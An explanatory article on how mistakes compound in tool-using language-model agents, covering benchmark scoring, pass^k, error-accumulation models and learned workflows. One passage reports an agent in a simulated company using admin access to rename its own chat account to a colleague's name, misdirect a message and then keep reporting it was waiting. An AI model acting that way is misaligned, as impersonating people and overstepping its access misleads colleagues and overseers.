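# Error propagation in tool-using language-model agents: from mistaken workflow steps to live services

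## How agents call tools, and how their success is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to work through a task. The model only produces text. Some of that text is ordinary messages to the user, and some is tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function with given arguments, such as looking up an order or cancelling a reservation. Businesses now use these agents to serve customers, so a tool call can transfer money or give up a customer's seat.

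An error propagates when later steps reuse a wrong state and carry it towards a failure. The wrong state may be a misread date, a step the agent wrongly counts as complete, or a rule missing from the procedure it follows. The mistake can occur many steps before the harm, and the call that does the harm often looks normal. These are accidents. Attacks, where someone plants instructions to mislead an agent, raise different questions and have their own literature.

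### The loop of messages, calls and results

Before a conversation starts, the developer gives the model the name, purpose and arguments of every available tool. When the user writes a message, the model either replies or issues a tool call, commonly in JSON, a standard text format for named fields. If the model issues a call, the surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces its next message or call, and the cycle repeats until the conversation ends. *WISE-Flow* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-observation loop. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including all messages, calls, results and error messages in order.

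The model has no direct view of the company's database. It works from the results of earlier calls and its own earlier messages, including any mistakes in them, and this is the basic way an early mistake reaches a later call. For example, a guess from turn 3 sits in the same text as a database result from turn 4, and by turn 10 the model may well treat the two alike.

The effect of an error depends heavily on whether it reaches a read call, which only fetches information, or a write call, which changes something outside the agent. Papers also call write calls "mutating". An agent that reads the wrong reservation loses a second or two and can read again, but if it cancels the wrong reservation, repeating the call won't restore it. Read calls can still cause harm, since bad writes often result from wrong or missing reads.

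### One cancellation, step by step

Take an invented airline whose agent handles cancellations in six steps.

| Step | Kind | Prerequisite (what must hold first) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the customer | read call | none |
| 2. Read the reservation | read call | the agent knows who the customer is |
| 3. Check the fare rules | read call | the agent knows the fare type |
| 4. Obtain a yes | message | the customer has heard the correct terms |
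| 5. Cancel | write call | the fare allows it and the customer has agreed |
| 6. Refund | write call | the cancellation went through and the fare rules give the amount |

A customer, Dana, asks the agent to cancel her Friday flight and refund her. She bought a Saver ticket three weeks ago for €240. The airline doesn't allow Saver tickets to be cancelled more than 24 hours after booking, but Dana could pay a fee to move the flight to another date. The agent should therefore decline to cancel the flight and explain why.

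Now suppose the agent skips step 3. It identifies Dana, reads reservation K7Q2M, finds a confirmed booking worth €240 and offers to cancel it for a full refund. Dana agrees. The agent calls `cancel_reservation` with the argument K7Q2M, the airline's system reports success, and the refund follows.

The call uses a real function on a real reservation, which belongs to Dana, and she both made the request and agreed to the terms. You can only tell that the call was wrong by comparing it with the fare rules. Her agreement gives no protection either, because the agent had no right to offer those terms. If the airline later takes back the refund, Dana will have neither her money nor her seat, which may by then belong to another passenger.

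The example assumes that the airline's cancel function doesn't check the fare itself. If the function had enforced the rule, the call would have returned an error message and the agent would have had a chance to recover. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for tools in general, separating malformed inputs, which typically trigger an error message, from well-formed inputs with the wrong content, which can go undetected and cause errors in later steps.

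### Fault, error and failure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents the terms that engineers of dependable computer systems have long used to separate the cause of a problem from its effects. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is a violation of the task's requirements. In Dana's case, the fault is the skipped check, and the error is the agent's working assumption that her ticket is refundable. The error exists from the moment the agent makes its offer, before any write call, and the offer, the cancellation and the refund are all based on it. The failure is the cancellation, which the airline's rules forbid.

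A malformed call that the agent notices and corrects is an error but not a failure. A run that ends with a correct final answer still counts as a failure if, along the way, the agent disclosed something it had no authority to disclose.

Wang and colleagues describe an odd chain of this kind in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The damage came from the only two changes the agent made outside itself in 98 actions, which were renaming the account and sending the misdirected message.

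Restarting that agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account name. Wang and colleagues stress the difference between an agent's own state, which a developer can save and reload, and its effects on a live service, meaning an external system with real users, money or data that the developer does not control. Ordinary software can retry a request safely by attaching the same key each time, so that the service can detect duplicates. A language model writes the request afresh on each retry, and the new version may not match the old key. Often the only option left is compensation, a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone, as when the airline buys Dana a seat on a later flight.

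### Why agents learn workflows

An agent might get the order of the six steps from a policy document, from its model's training, or from a workflow, which is a reusable description of the steps in a kind of task, their order and their conditions. Zhou and colleagues argue for learning workflows from past runs because agents make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks, fail repeatedly in similar ways and behave differently from one run to the next, and because retraining or hand-patching an agent for each new setting is expensive. *Learning on the Job* (2026) adds that organisations have internal knowledge that was not in any model's training data.

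The aim is reasonable because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, many failures in such services are procedural and have little to do with language. The agent writes fluent, polite messages but takes the steps in an invalid order. Their workflow format therefore includes a short task description, an ordered list of milestones, and a block for each action that states its prerequisites and the next step for each kind of result. A language model writes these workflows by comparing successful runs with faulty ones, a process called workflow induction.

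A learned procedure can also be the source of an error. Suppose every recorded cancellation involved a flexible ticket. Since no run went wrong for lack of a fare check, the induced workflow may leave out step 3 as an unnecessary read. Every later run that follows the workflow then repeats the omission, which does no visible harm until a customer tries to cancel a Saver ticket.

An agent can still make mistakes when the workflow is correct, because it has to work out which step it has reached, a task known as progress localisation. If Dana has two reservations and the agent has checked the fare rules for only one, it may count step 3 as complete for both and get the second cancellation wrong.

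### ToolSandbox: credit for steps, zero for forbidden events

Researchers mostly measure this in a sandbox, a test environment whose tools act on simulated data so that nothing outside it changes. Two sandboxes recur throughout the research on tool-using agents, and they score runs quite differently.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) shows individual steps in more detail. The team, at Apple, wrote 1,032 test scenarios around 34 tools for everyday phone tasks such as messages, reminders, contacts and settings. Many of the tools are stateful, meaning they inspect, change or depend on a stored state of the simulated world. Sending a text message, for example, requires a mobile connection, which can't be switched on in low-battery mode. The user doesn't mention these requirements, so the agent has to discover them, usually from an error message, and then backtrack. A language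 model plays the user in the conversation.

Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a text while the mobile connection is off. The connection setting must change to on, and the agent must search the contacts with the right arguments, in either order. The agent must then make the send call, and the stored message must have exactly the right phone number and roughly the right wording. The milestones form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that show which milestones must come before others and leave the rest of the order free.

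A scoring program then compares every milestone with every turn of the run and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It looks for the assignment of milestones to turns that respects the arrows and has the highest average:

score₊ = the maximum, over permitted assignments, of (1/m) × (sim₁ + sim₂ + … + simₘ)

where m is the number of milestones and simᵢ the similarity between milestone i and its assigned turn. Forbidden events, which Lu and colleagues call minefields, get a score₋ by the same method. The final score is score₊ if score₋ is zero, and 0 otherwise. A run that fully meets three of four milestones and misses the fourth gets 0.75, but if it also sets off a minefield it gets nothing.

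In this style, Dana's task would have a milestone for reading the fare rules and a minefield for any cancellation of K7Q2M. The faulty run would score 0 no matter how many milestones it met. In practice, minefields appear mainly in tasks that the agent cannot complete with the tools it has, where it may invent an argument and carry on.

Partial credit makes the headline scores easy to misread. GPT-4o, the best of the 13 models in the 2024 paper, had an average similarity score of 73.0 out of 100, which does not mean it completed 73% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues also list mandatory confirmation and authentication, steps 4 and 1 of the cancellation, among the omissions from their benchmark. This is a considerable gap for customer service.

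### τ-bench: the state of the database at the end

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, published the benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench) in 2024, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent receives a written policy to follow and must find out, through conversation, what a simulated customer wants. The airline domain has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Both domains have six read tools, while the airline domain has six write tools and the retail domain has seven.

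τ-bench scores a run by its results, regardless of the steps the agent took to reach them. A program compares the final database with the one that the task's reference actions produce. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any required information, such as a total price. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so there is no partial credit. Lu and colleagues overstate the requirement when they describe τ-bench as demanding one predetermined sequence of actions. Only one end state counts as correct, but read calls don't change the database, so an agent can make them in any order or make extra ones.

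This is a limitation for studying error propagation. In Dana's case the check works, because the cancelled reservation differs from the untouched one in the reference database. If she had a flexible ticket instead, an agent that never looked at the fare rules would end with the same database as one that did, and both would score 1. The check also doesn't detect whether the customer said yes to the cancellation, as long as she wanted it. A pass therefore shows that the outcome was right this time, but it is little evidence that the agent's procedure would work for the next customer. Some of the tasks are also faulty, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that invalid ones remain even after revision.

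*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools. The agent cannot operate the customer's phone, so it must talk the customer through the repair. Each telecom task is built from small blocks. One function creates a problem, for instance by switching on airplane mode, another solves it, and an assertion tests whether the phone works. A program combined these blocks into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

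A τ²-bench task can draw on several kinds of test:

- the two original checks, on the database and on required information;
- assertions about the final state, such as whether the phone has service;
- statements in ordinary language about the conversation, such as whether the agent diagnosed the cause;
- action matching, which looks for every reference action somewhere in the trajectory.

Only action matching could catch a skipped fare check, provided the task's author had listed that check among the reference actions. The paper uses only state assertions for telecom, but 20 of the 114 telecom tasks in the October 2025 software release also require matching actions, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026).

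Later versions mostly widen the range of tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released on 18 March 2026, adds new domains and corrects the old ones. Its banking domain comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) and requires the agent to find the rules in about 700 linked documents. *τ-Voice* (2026) tests agents in live speech, with noise and interruptions. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) uses 53 tasks to test the building of an entire agent. In ten of them, the client's software has hidden faults for the builder to discover.

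The March 2026 release also changed how retail tasks are scored. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* reports that scoring for 112 retail tasks now combines the database check with a language model's judgment of a set of statements, although only 40 of those tasks include any statements to judge. The release changed the reference actions or the customer's instructions in some tasks but kept the same task identifiers. Retail figures from before and after the release are not comparable, even when both are labeled τ²-bench.

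### pass^k: succeeding every time

An airline cares less about whether its agent can handle a cancellation than about whether it does so every time. τ-bench introduced a measure for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

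where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula asks what share of all possible groups of k attempts consists entirely of successes. A benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks.

With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^1 is 8/10 = 0.80. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten attempts, and 70 of them include only successes, so pass^4 is 70/210 = 0.33. This estimate is unbiased when the attempts are independent. Raising 0.80 to the fourth power gives 0.41 instead. That method overestimates pass^4 on average, because an observed success rate that is too high by chance raises the fourth power more than one that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

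Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The same eight successes in ten give a pass@4 of 1, because any four of the ten attempts include at least one success. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can test four drafts and discard three, but not for write calls on a live service, where every attempt takes effect.

Comparing pass^1 with pass^k also shows how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 0.5 on both pass^1 and pass^4, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0.5 on pass^1 but about 0.06 on pass^4. Real agents fall in between. In the first τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about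 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks reliably and others rarely or inconsistently.

pass^k says nothing about how bad a failure is. An agent that wrongly refuses to cancel a flexible ticket and an agent that wrongly cancels Dana's both score 0, though the refused customer can simply ask again. It also presupposes that the testers reset the database before each attempt, which no live service does.

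### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have several sources of evidence besides benchmark scores. They use mathematical models to calculate how small error rates add up over long runs, given assumptions about whether one mistake makes the next more likely. In experiments, they change one thing at a time, such as the workflow or the agent's record of its progress, and compare the results. Some read failed runs line by line to find where the failure began, or audit the benchmarks' answer keys. Others compare simulated customers and tools with real ones. Accident reports from live services show actual damage but seldom include the number of successful runs. Researchers also test whether a safeguard placed between the agent and the write call would have stopped the agent in time.

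## Mathematical models of accumulating errors

The simplest model of a long run assumes that every step has the same probability p of being correct, that the steps don't affect each other, and that one wrong step ruins the run. An agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. If it gets 99% of its steps right, it completes the six steps of a cancellation 94% of the time, but 50 steps only 61% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time.

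The same formula gives the length H at which success falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, the chance that a whole run succeeds falls to s = 0.5 after about 69 steps (0.693 / 0.01005). An airline that wants 90% of its runs to succeed can use the same agent for only about 10 steps per run.

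In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic lesson from this formula, which people usually cite as bad news for agents. When p is close to 1, a small gain in accuracy greatly increases the length of task an agent can complete. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the score on a single-step test by only half a point, but it doubles the 50% length to about 138 steps.

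### Adding recovery

Agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step repairs 80% of its errors before they matter, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and its probability of success over 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.82.

| Effective error rate per step | Success at 6 steps | At 50 steps | At 100 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
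| 5% | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 14 steps |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 69 steps |
| 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 346 steps |

The 80% repair rate is only an illustration. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports measured rates for errors that came after an earlier successful recovery. Agents repaired 56.8% of these errors overall, 76.0% when the new error was of the same type as the old one and 47.5% when it was of a different type. If the 56.8% rate also held for first errors, and if every repair came in time, the success rate at 100 steps would be about 0.65.

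The second condition is hard to meet. In Dana's case, the agent can make up for the skipped fare check only until it calls the cancel function. The repair rate therefore depends on when the next write call occurs, which a single average for the whole run doesn't show.

### What the formula assumes

A model that assumes the same error rate at every step ignores differences in difficulty. Reading a reservation is easier than applying a fare rule, and some tasks are easier throughout. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%. If every step had that error rate, the agent would succeed on 37% of 100-step tasks. It actually succeeds on 57%, because it always completes the easy half.

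A model that counts every error as a task failure underestimates how often the agent succeeds, because some errors do almost no harm. For example, an agent may open the wrong reservation, see the wrong name and then open the right one.

**A fixed number of steps.** Errors often add steps, such as retries and extra searches, and each added step is another chance to make a mistake.

Whether errors are independent matters only if the agent can recover from them. If any error ruins the run, it doesn't matter whether one error makes another more likely, because the run has already failed. When recovery is possible, an agent that errs more often after a mistake is less likely to recover, and it has more opportunities to make a harmful call before anyone stops it.

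### The square law from imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's recorded actions, studied this kind of dependence long before language-model agents existed. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell showed that the total penalty for a copying program's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

The recordings only cover situations that the expert got into. Say the copy errs at a rate ε in those situations. Its first error may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has learned nothing, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. In a run of T steps, a first error at step t can therefore cost T − t + 1 wrong steps instead of one. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected cost of at most

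ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

which grows roughly with T². With ε at 1%, this worst case works out at about 0.5 wrong steps in a run of 10 and about 2 in a run of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the cost. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) contrasts this with ordinary classification, where T separate predictions would lead you to expect a total that grows only in proportion to T.

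The square law gives an upper bound on errors. Errors can't keep growing with the square of the run's length, because a run of T steps has at most T wrong ones. At 100 steps the worst case is about 37 wrong steps, below the 50 that the formula allows. The result applies to language-model agents only by analogy, since their training goes well beyond copying. But the gap in the recordings affects agents too, because a workflow induced only from successful cancellations contains no example of what to do after a skipped fare check.

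### A martingale bound for tool calls

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, come to a more reassuring conclusion. They study agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, and they measure how far each response departs from an ideal one:

Δ = (1 − λ) × fact mismatch + λ × embedding distance

The fact mismatch is 1 minus the weighted share of all facts in either text that appear in both. The embedding distance compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets the balance between them. The total distortion D(T) is the sum of Δ over T tool calls.

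Now imagine forecasting the final total after every call, using everything that has happened so far. A good forecast has no predictable drift, so its expected next value equals its present value. A sequence with this property is a martingale. If one response can move the forecast by at most c, a standard result called Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can exceed its expected value. With probability at least 1 − η, the excess stays below

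c × √(2T × ln(1/η)), where c = 1 + α / (1 − βB)

Here β is the fraction of a response's influence that survives each further step, B is the number of later queries that one response can directly affect, and α scales the effect. The proof requires βB < 1, so that influence fades. The excess grows with √T, so a run four times as long can deviate only twice as far from its expected total.

In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, distortion rose by about 0.5 per step in chains of up to 60 steps. Qwen2-7B's distortion averaged 5.26 after ten steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that their result rules out exponential growth of errors, and they advise developers to have the agent fetch the facts again from an authoritative source (re-grounding) about every 9 steps.

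I̶t is worth checking how much of this the mathematics really supports.

 

Linear growth follows from the measure, since no step can add more than 1, and even an agent that got everything wrong would show it. The limit on the excess is also loose. With α = 1, β = 0.7, B = 1 and 95% confidence, it allows an excess of about 34 after ten steps, when the total can't be higher than 10. Fan and colleagues used a smaller constant in their experiments, suited to steadily fading influence, but the upper limit for Qwen2-7B at ten steps was still 9.15 out of 10, which almost any agent would satisfy.

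The 9-step interval comes from finding when 0.7ʰ drops below 5%. With β = 0.9, the same rule gives 29 steps, so developers who follow it would check less often when errors last longer, when they should check more often. The value 0.7 also reflects the test more than agents in general, because Fan and colleagues generated each follow-up query from earlier ones with probability 0.7. A better time to fetch the facts again is just before a write call, whatever the step number, because a write can come before step 9, as when Dana's agent cancels her flight at step 5.

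All of this also depends on the influence of earlier errors fading. The test tools only looked up stored facts and share prices, and they always gave the same answer to the same query, whereas the effect of cancelling a reservation doesn't fade. Some errors in the text also persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) planted a wrong count in a model's history and found it still uncorrected 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs.

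The measure is also weak for customer service because the program that extracts facts looks for noun phrases of two or more words. "The ticket is refundable" and "The ticket is not refundable" contain the same one, "the ticket", so their fact mismatch would be zero. Fan and colleagues also report that raising λ from 0 to 1 reduces distortion by 80%, but λ appears only in the measure, so the reduction comes from changing how distortion is calculated rather than from improving the agent.

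### Planting mistakes in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether past mistakes cause new ones. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running sum. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time.

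The best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B without a thinking mode, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers use the term "self-conditioning" for this effect, in which errors in the context make further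 errors more likely.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the planted errors increased.

This is strong evidence against independence, because the experimenters set the error rate themselves and kept the length fixed. But self-conditioning doesn't explain the collapse by turn 15. That figure includes only error-free runs, so a run drops out at its first mistake, before self-conditioning can begin. The early collapse must come from errors that models make when their history contains no earlier mistakes.

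Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Thinking mode**, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.
- **A shorter context**, which kept only the most recent turns, improved the performance of Gemma3-12B.
- **Self-checking** had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context sooner, while Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

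The shorter context works here because a running sum depends only on the last total and the next word. An agent that dropped its early turns might lose the fare rules or forget that it had already sent a refund. Thinking mode may also have succeeded partly because of the task. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, but an agent mid-transaction often has to rely on what it did before.

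### Later tests of self-conditioning

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic effect but casts doubt on thinking as a general cure. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and then asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points across eight kinds of task. On a set of hard competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 65% to 41% after it saw one wrong solution. Telling models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their performance.

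The strongest models' scores fell much less. On the same problems, GPT-5 dropped from 88.8% to 88.1%, though on another set it lost about six points. Cheng and colleagues also kept only questions that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and results on such questions are the easiest to shift in either direction.

I think the two results are compatible. 

In the running sum, a thinking model could ignore its earlier answers, but Cheng and colleagues' instructions made the models read the wrong solution closely. A tool-using agent often cannot ignore its earlier calls, because its next call depends on them.

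*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested which mistakes seven open-weight models make on multiple-choice science questions after seeing an error. More than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake that the user or the model itself had made earlier in the conversation. With four options per question, a wrong answer chosen at random would match a single earlier mistake a third of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, whether or not it was correct.

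Neither study involved tool calls. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures from three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that such judgments are subjective.

### Is the failure rate constant?

A separate debate uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by the time a human would need for them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

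The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32, or about a third, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a smaller fraction, between a sixth and a quarter. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data can't support that conclusion either, because of the mixture of easy and hard tasks described above. Among long tasks, the successes come mostly from the easy ones, so the overall failure rate seems to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

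Repeated runs can help test whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, the share of one-hour tasks that the agent solves in both of two attempts should equal the share of equally difficult two-hour tasks that it solves in one attempt, since both require two hours without failure. If the agent solves a larger share of the one-hour tasks twice, its failure rate rises within a task.

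Zhao compared attempts made at different times in METR's older data and found signs of a rising failure rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, the same comparison showed this for three of five. When he used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of ten models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length and that a long task is like a short one continued. Zhao concedes that long tasks may be harder per minute. It is still unclear whether the failure rate rises or falls, and a minute of human software work may contain many tool calls or none.

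Serval's experiment measured errors over 400 easy steps. A non-thinking Qwen3-8B became worse at recognising records it had seen before, and its error rate rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Part of the rise comes from the experiment's design, because the hardest repeats, 150 or 300 steps apart, could only occur late. In the same runs, the model made no mistakes in a simple count of the records. A single p for that model would not show that the error rate rose or that it differed between the two tasks.

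### Which error does the damage

A formula that only counts errors weights a misspelt greeting the same as a wrong refund. If two agents have the same error rate per step, pⁿ gives them the same probability of completing n steps without an error, even if one errs only on read calls and the other only on write calls.

A simple formula for the expected harm per run multiplies each kind of error's chance of occurring by the chance that the agent fails to repair it in time and by the loss it causes, then adds up the results. Suppose the agent misreads a customer's name in 5% of runs, repairs 90% of these errors, and each remaining one costs the airline €2. The expected cost is €0.01 per run. If the agent skips the fare check in 1% of runs, never notices, and the airline loses €240 each time, the expected cost is €2.40 per run, even though this error is one-fifth as common.

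The repair rate and the loss are hard to estimate, and neither can be calculated from p. The repair rate depends on whether the tool returns an error message and how soon the next write call comes, while the loss depends on what that call changes and whether anyone can reverse it.

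## Experiments on workflows learned from past runs

The formulas above assume that mistakes arise separately in each run, but a fault in a learned workflow recurs in every run that uses the workflow. If an agent forgets the fare check 1% of the time, 1,000 requests to cancel Saver tickets lead to about 10 wrong refunds. The number could be close to 1,000 if the workflow omits the check and nothing else prompts the agent to make it.

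### How WISE-Flow builds a workflow

Zhou and colleagues start from full logs of past runs. Their agent attempts each task ten times at a high temperature setting so that its output varies more between runs.

A program then sorts each task's runs into clean successes (no tool errors), recovered successes (the agent hit an error and got past it), and failures. It pairs a clean success with a recovered or failed run to make the difference between them easier to see. For example, the agent might turn off low-battery mode before switching on the mobile connection in one run, but skip that step in another and get an error message. Comparing the two suggests, more clearly than either run alone, that low-battery mode must be off before the connection can be switched on.

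The model that runs the agent also writes the workflow, in three passes:

1. **Analysis.** It labels each action in the logs as essential, an alternative path, a decision point, an error or a retry.
2. **Drafting.** It writes a first version in the workflow format described earlier.
3. **Revision.** It compares the draft with the logs and removes or repairs whatever they don't support.

One of the resulting workflows covers reading the user's latest text message. Its three steps are to find the newest message's timestamp, fetch the message and show it to the user. The general prerequisites are that the user has at least one message and that the system has permission to access messages.

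When a new request comes in, the agent retrieves the three most similar workflows, uses its last successful tool call to estimate which step it has reached, and uses the model to check whether the next action's prerequisites hold. It then receives a short list of suggested actions with each prerequisite marked as met or unmet. The agent may ignore the suggestions, and on τ²-bench its instructions give the company's policy priority over them.

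### What can go wrong during induction

Zhou and colleagues concede that the model may require a particular order when order doesn't matter, include needless steps or invent prerequisites. These faults mostly waste time. The permission to access messages may itself be an invented prerequisite. The checker must mark a prerequisite as unmet unless the record of past actions clearly shows that it was met, so if no tool ever reports such a permission, the checker will flag it every time. An agent that acts on the warning will then ask the user a pointless question.

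A missing condition is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. Zhou and colleagues recognise that a model may omit vital constraints when it writes a workflow straight from logs, and they designed the three passes partly to prevent this. The revision pass can delete prerequisites that have no support in the logs, but it uses the same logs as the draft, so it cannot discover a prerequisite that they don't reveal.

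Take again the airline whose past cancellations all involved refundable tickets, and suppose there were ten of them. Nine runs are clean successes, five with a fare check and four without. In the tenth, the agent tries to cancel before identifying the customer, gets an error message and recovers. The only informative contrast is between the tenth run and a clean one, and it concerns identification. The prompt for the analysis pass also asks for the most direct and efficient path, which favours the four shorter runs. The cancel step might come out like this:

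| Condition for cancelling | In the workflow? | What the ten logs show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has identified the customer | yes | one run hit an error without it |
| The agent has read the reservation | yes | all successful cancellations followed it |
| The customer has agreed | yes | all successful cancellations followed it |
| The fare allows cancellation | no | always true, so no run depended on checking it |

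When Dana asks to cancel her Saver ticket, the checker reports that all the listed prerequisites are met. She could end up worse off than if the agent had no workflow, because an agent working from the policy document alone might have looked up the fare. The policy still takes priority, but the agent has to notice the conflict on its own.

More logs won't necessarily fix this. If a later run wrongly cancels a Saver ticket, the cancel function still reports success, and the log shows no error. Unless somebody labels the run a failure, the program will count it as a clean success and the next workflow will be learned from it. A benchmark's scoring program labels failures automatically, but an airline would have to audit its own records to find them.

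In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write guidance for command-line tasks from three successful and two failed runs, with or without labels showing which runs had succeeded. An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75% of one set of tasks with the labelled guidance and 40% with the unlabelled version. It solved 50% with no guidance, so the guidance from unlabelled runs lowered its success rate.

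### Gains on familiar tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared an agent using their workflows with an agent with no memory and with agents that reuse experience in other ways, on the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Reflexion stores written reflections on past runs, REMEMBERER stores individual actions with an estimate of their value, and AutoGuide stores conditional rules. Each agent attempted every task three times.

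| Memory | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pass^1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pass^3 | Qwen3-235B, pass^1 | Qwen3-235B, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.272 | 0.395 | 0.132 |
| Reflexion | 0.535 | 0.377 | 0.345 | 0.167 |
| REMEMBERER | 0.523 | 0.368 | 0.319 | 0.097 |
| AutoGuide | 0.453 | 0.333 | 0.322 | 0.149 |
| WISE-Flow | 0.564 | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0.193 |

With Claude, the agent solved 48 tasks in all three attempts, up from 31. Plain written reflections also helped considerably, so much of the gain doesn't depend on workflows. On pass^1, WISE-Flow beat Reflexion by 10 successful runs out of 342.

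With Qwen, WISE-Flow left the average success rate unchanged, and the other three kinds of memory lowered it. The number of tasks that Qwen solved every time still rose from 15 to 22, so its successes became more concentrated in particular tasks but not more frequent. Since Qwen also wrote the workflows it used, the experiment doesn't show whether it wrote poor ones or followed good ones badly. Giving Qwen the workflows that Claude wrote would help to show which.

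Zhou and colleagues also introduce a score that should reflect errors along the way. It combines the share of milestones reached, R, with the share of actions that caused no error, P:

F = 26PR / (25P + R)

The constants were chosen to weight milestones far more heavily than errors, so a high F is weak evidence that an agent made few mistakes. An agent that reaches every milestone while half its actions fail still scores 0.96, whereas one that makes no errors but reaches half the milestones scores 0.51.

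### Which parts of the method matter

Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation of the method on 76 ToolSandbox tasks. Agents succeeded in 93.5% of runs with workflows from full logs, and in 89.6% when the logs lacked tool feedback such as error messages. The difference makes sense because a tool's error message often states the prerequisite. It also suggests that induction will do worst where tools accept wrong calls without returning an error.

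They then gave Claude the same kind of experience in different forms:

| Form of experience | Success | Success without any tool error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Raw logs | 88.9% | 71.6% |
| Plain-text workflow | 93.0% | 70.9% |
| Structured workflow with prerequisites | 93.5% | 85.0% |

The structure barely changed how often the agent succeeded in the end, but the agent made far fewer mistakes along the way. The right-hand column counts only mistakes that a tool reported, so it would not include a well-formed call with the wrong content, like Dana's cancellation.

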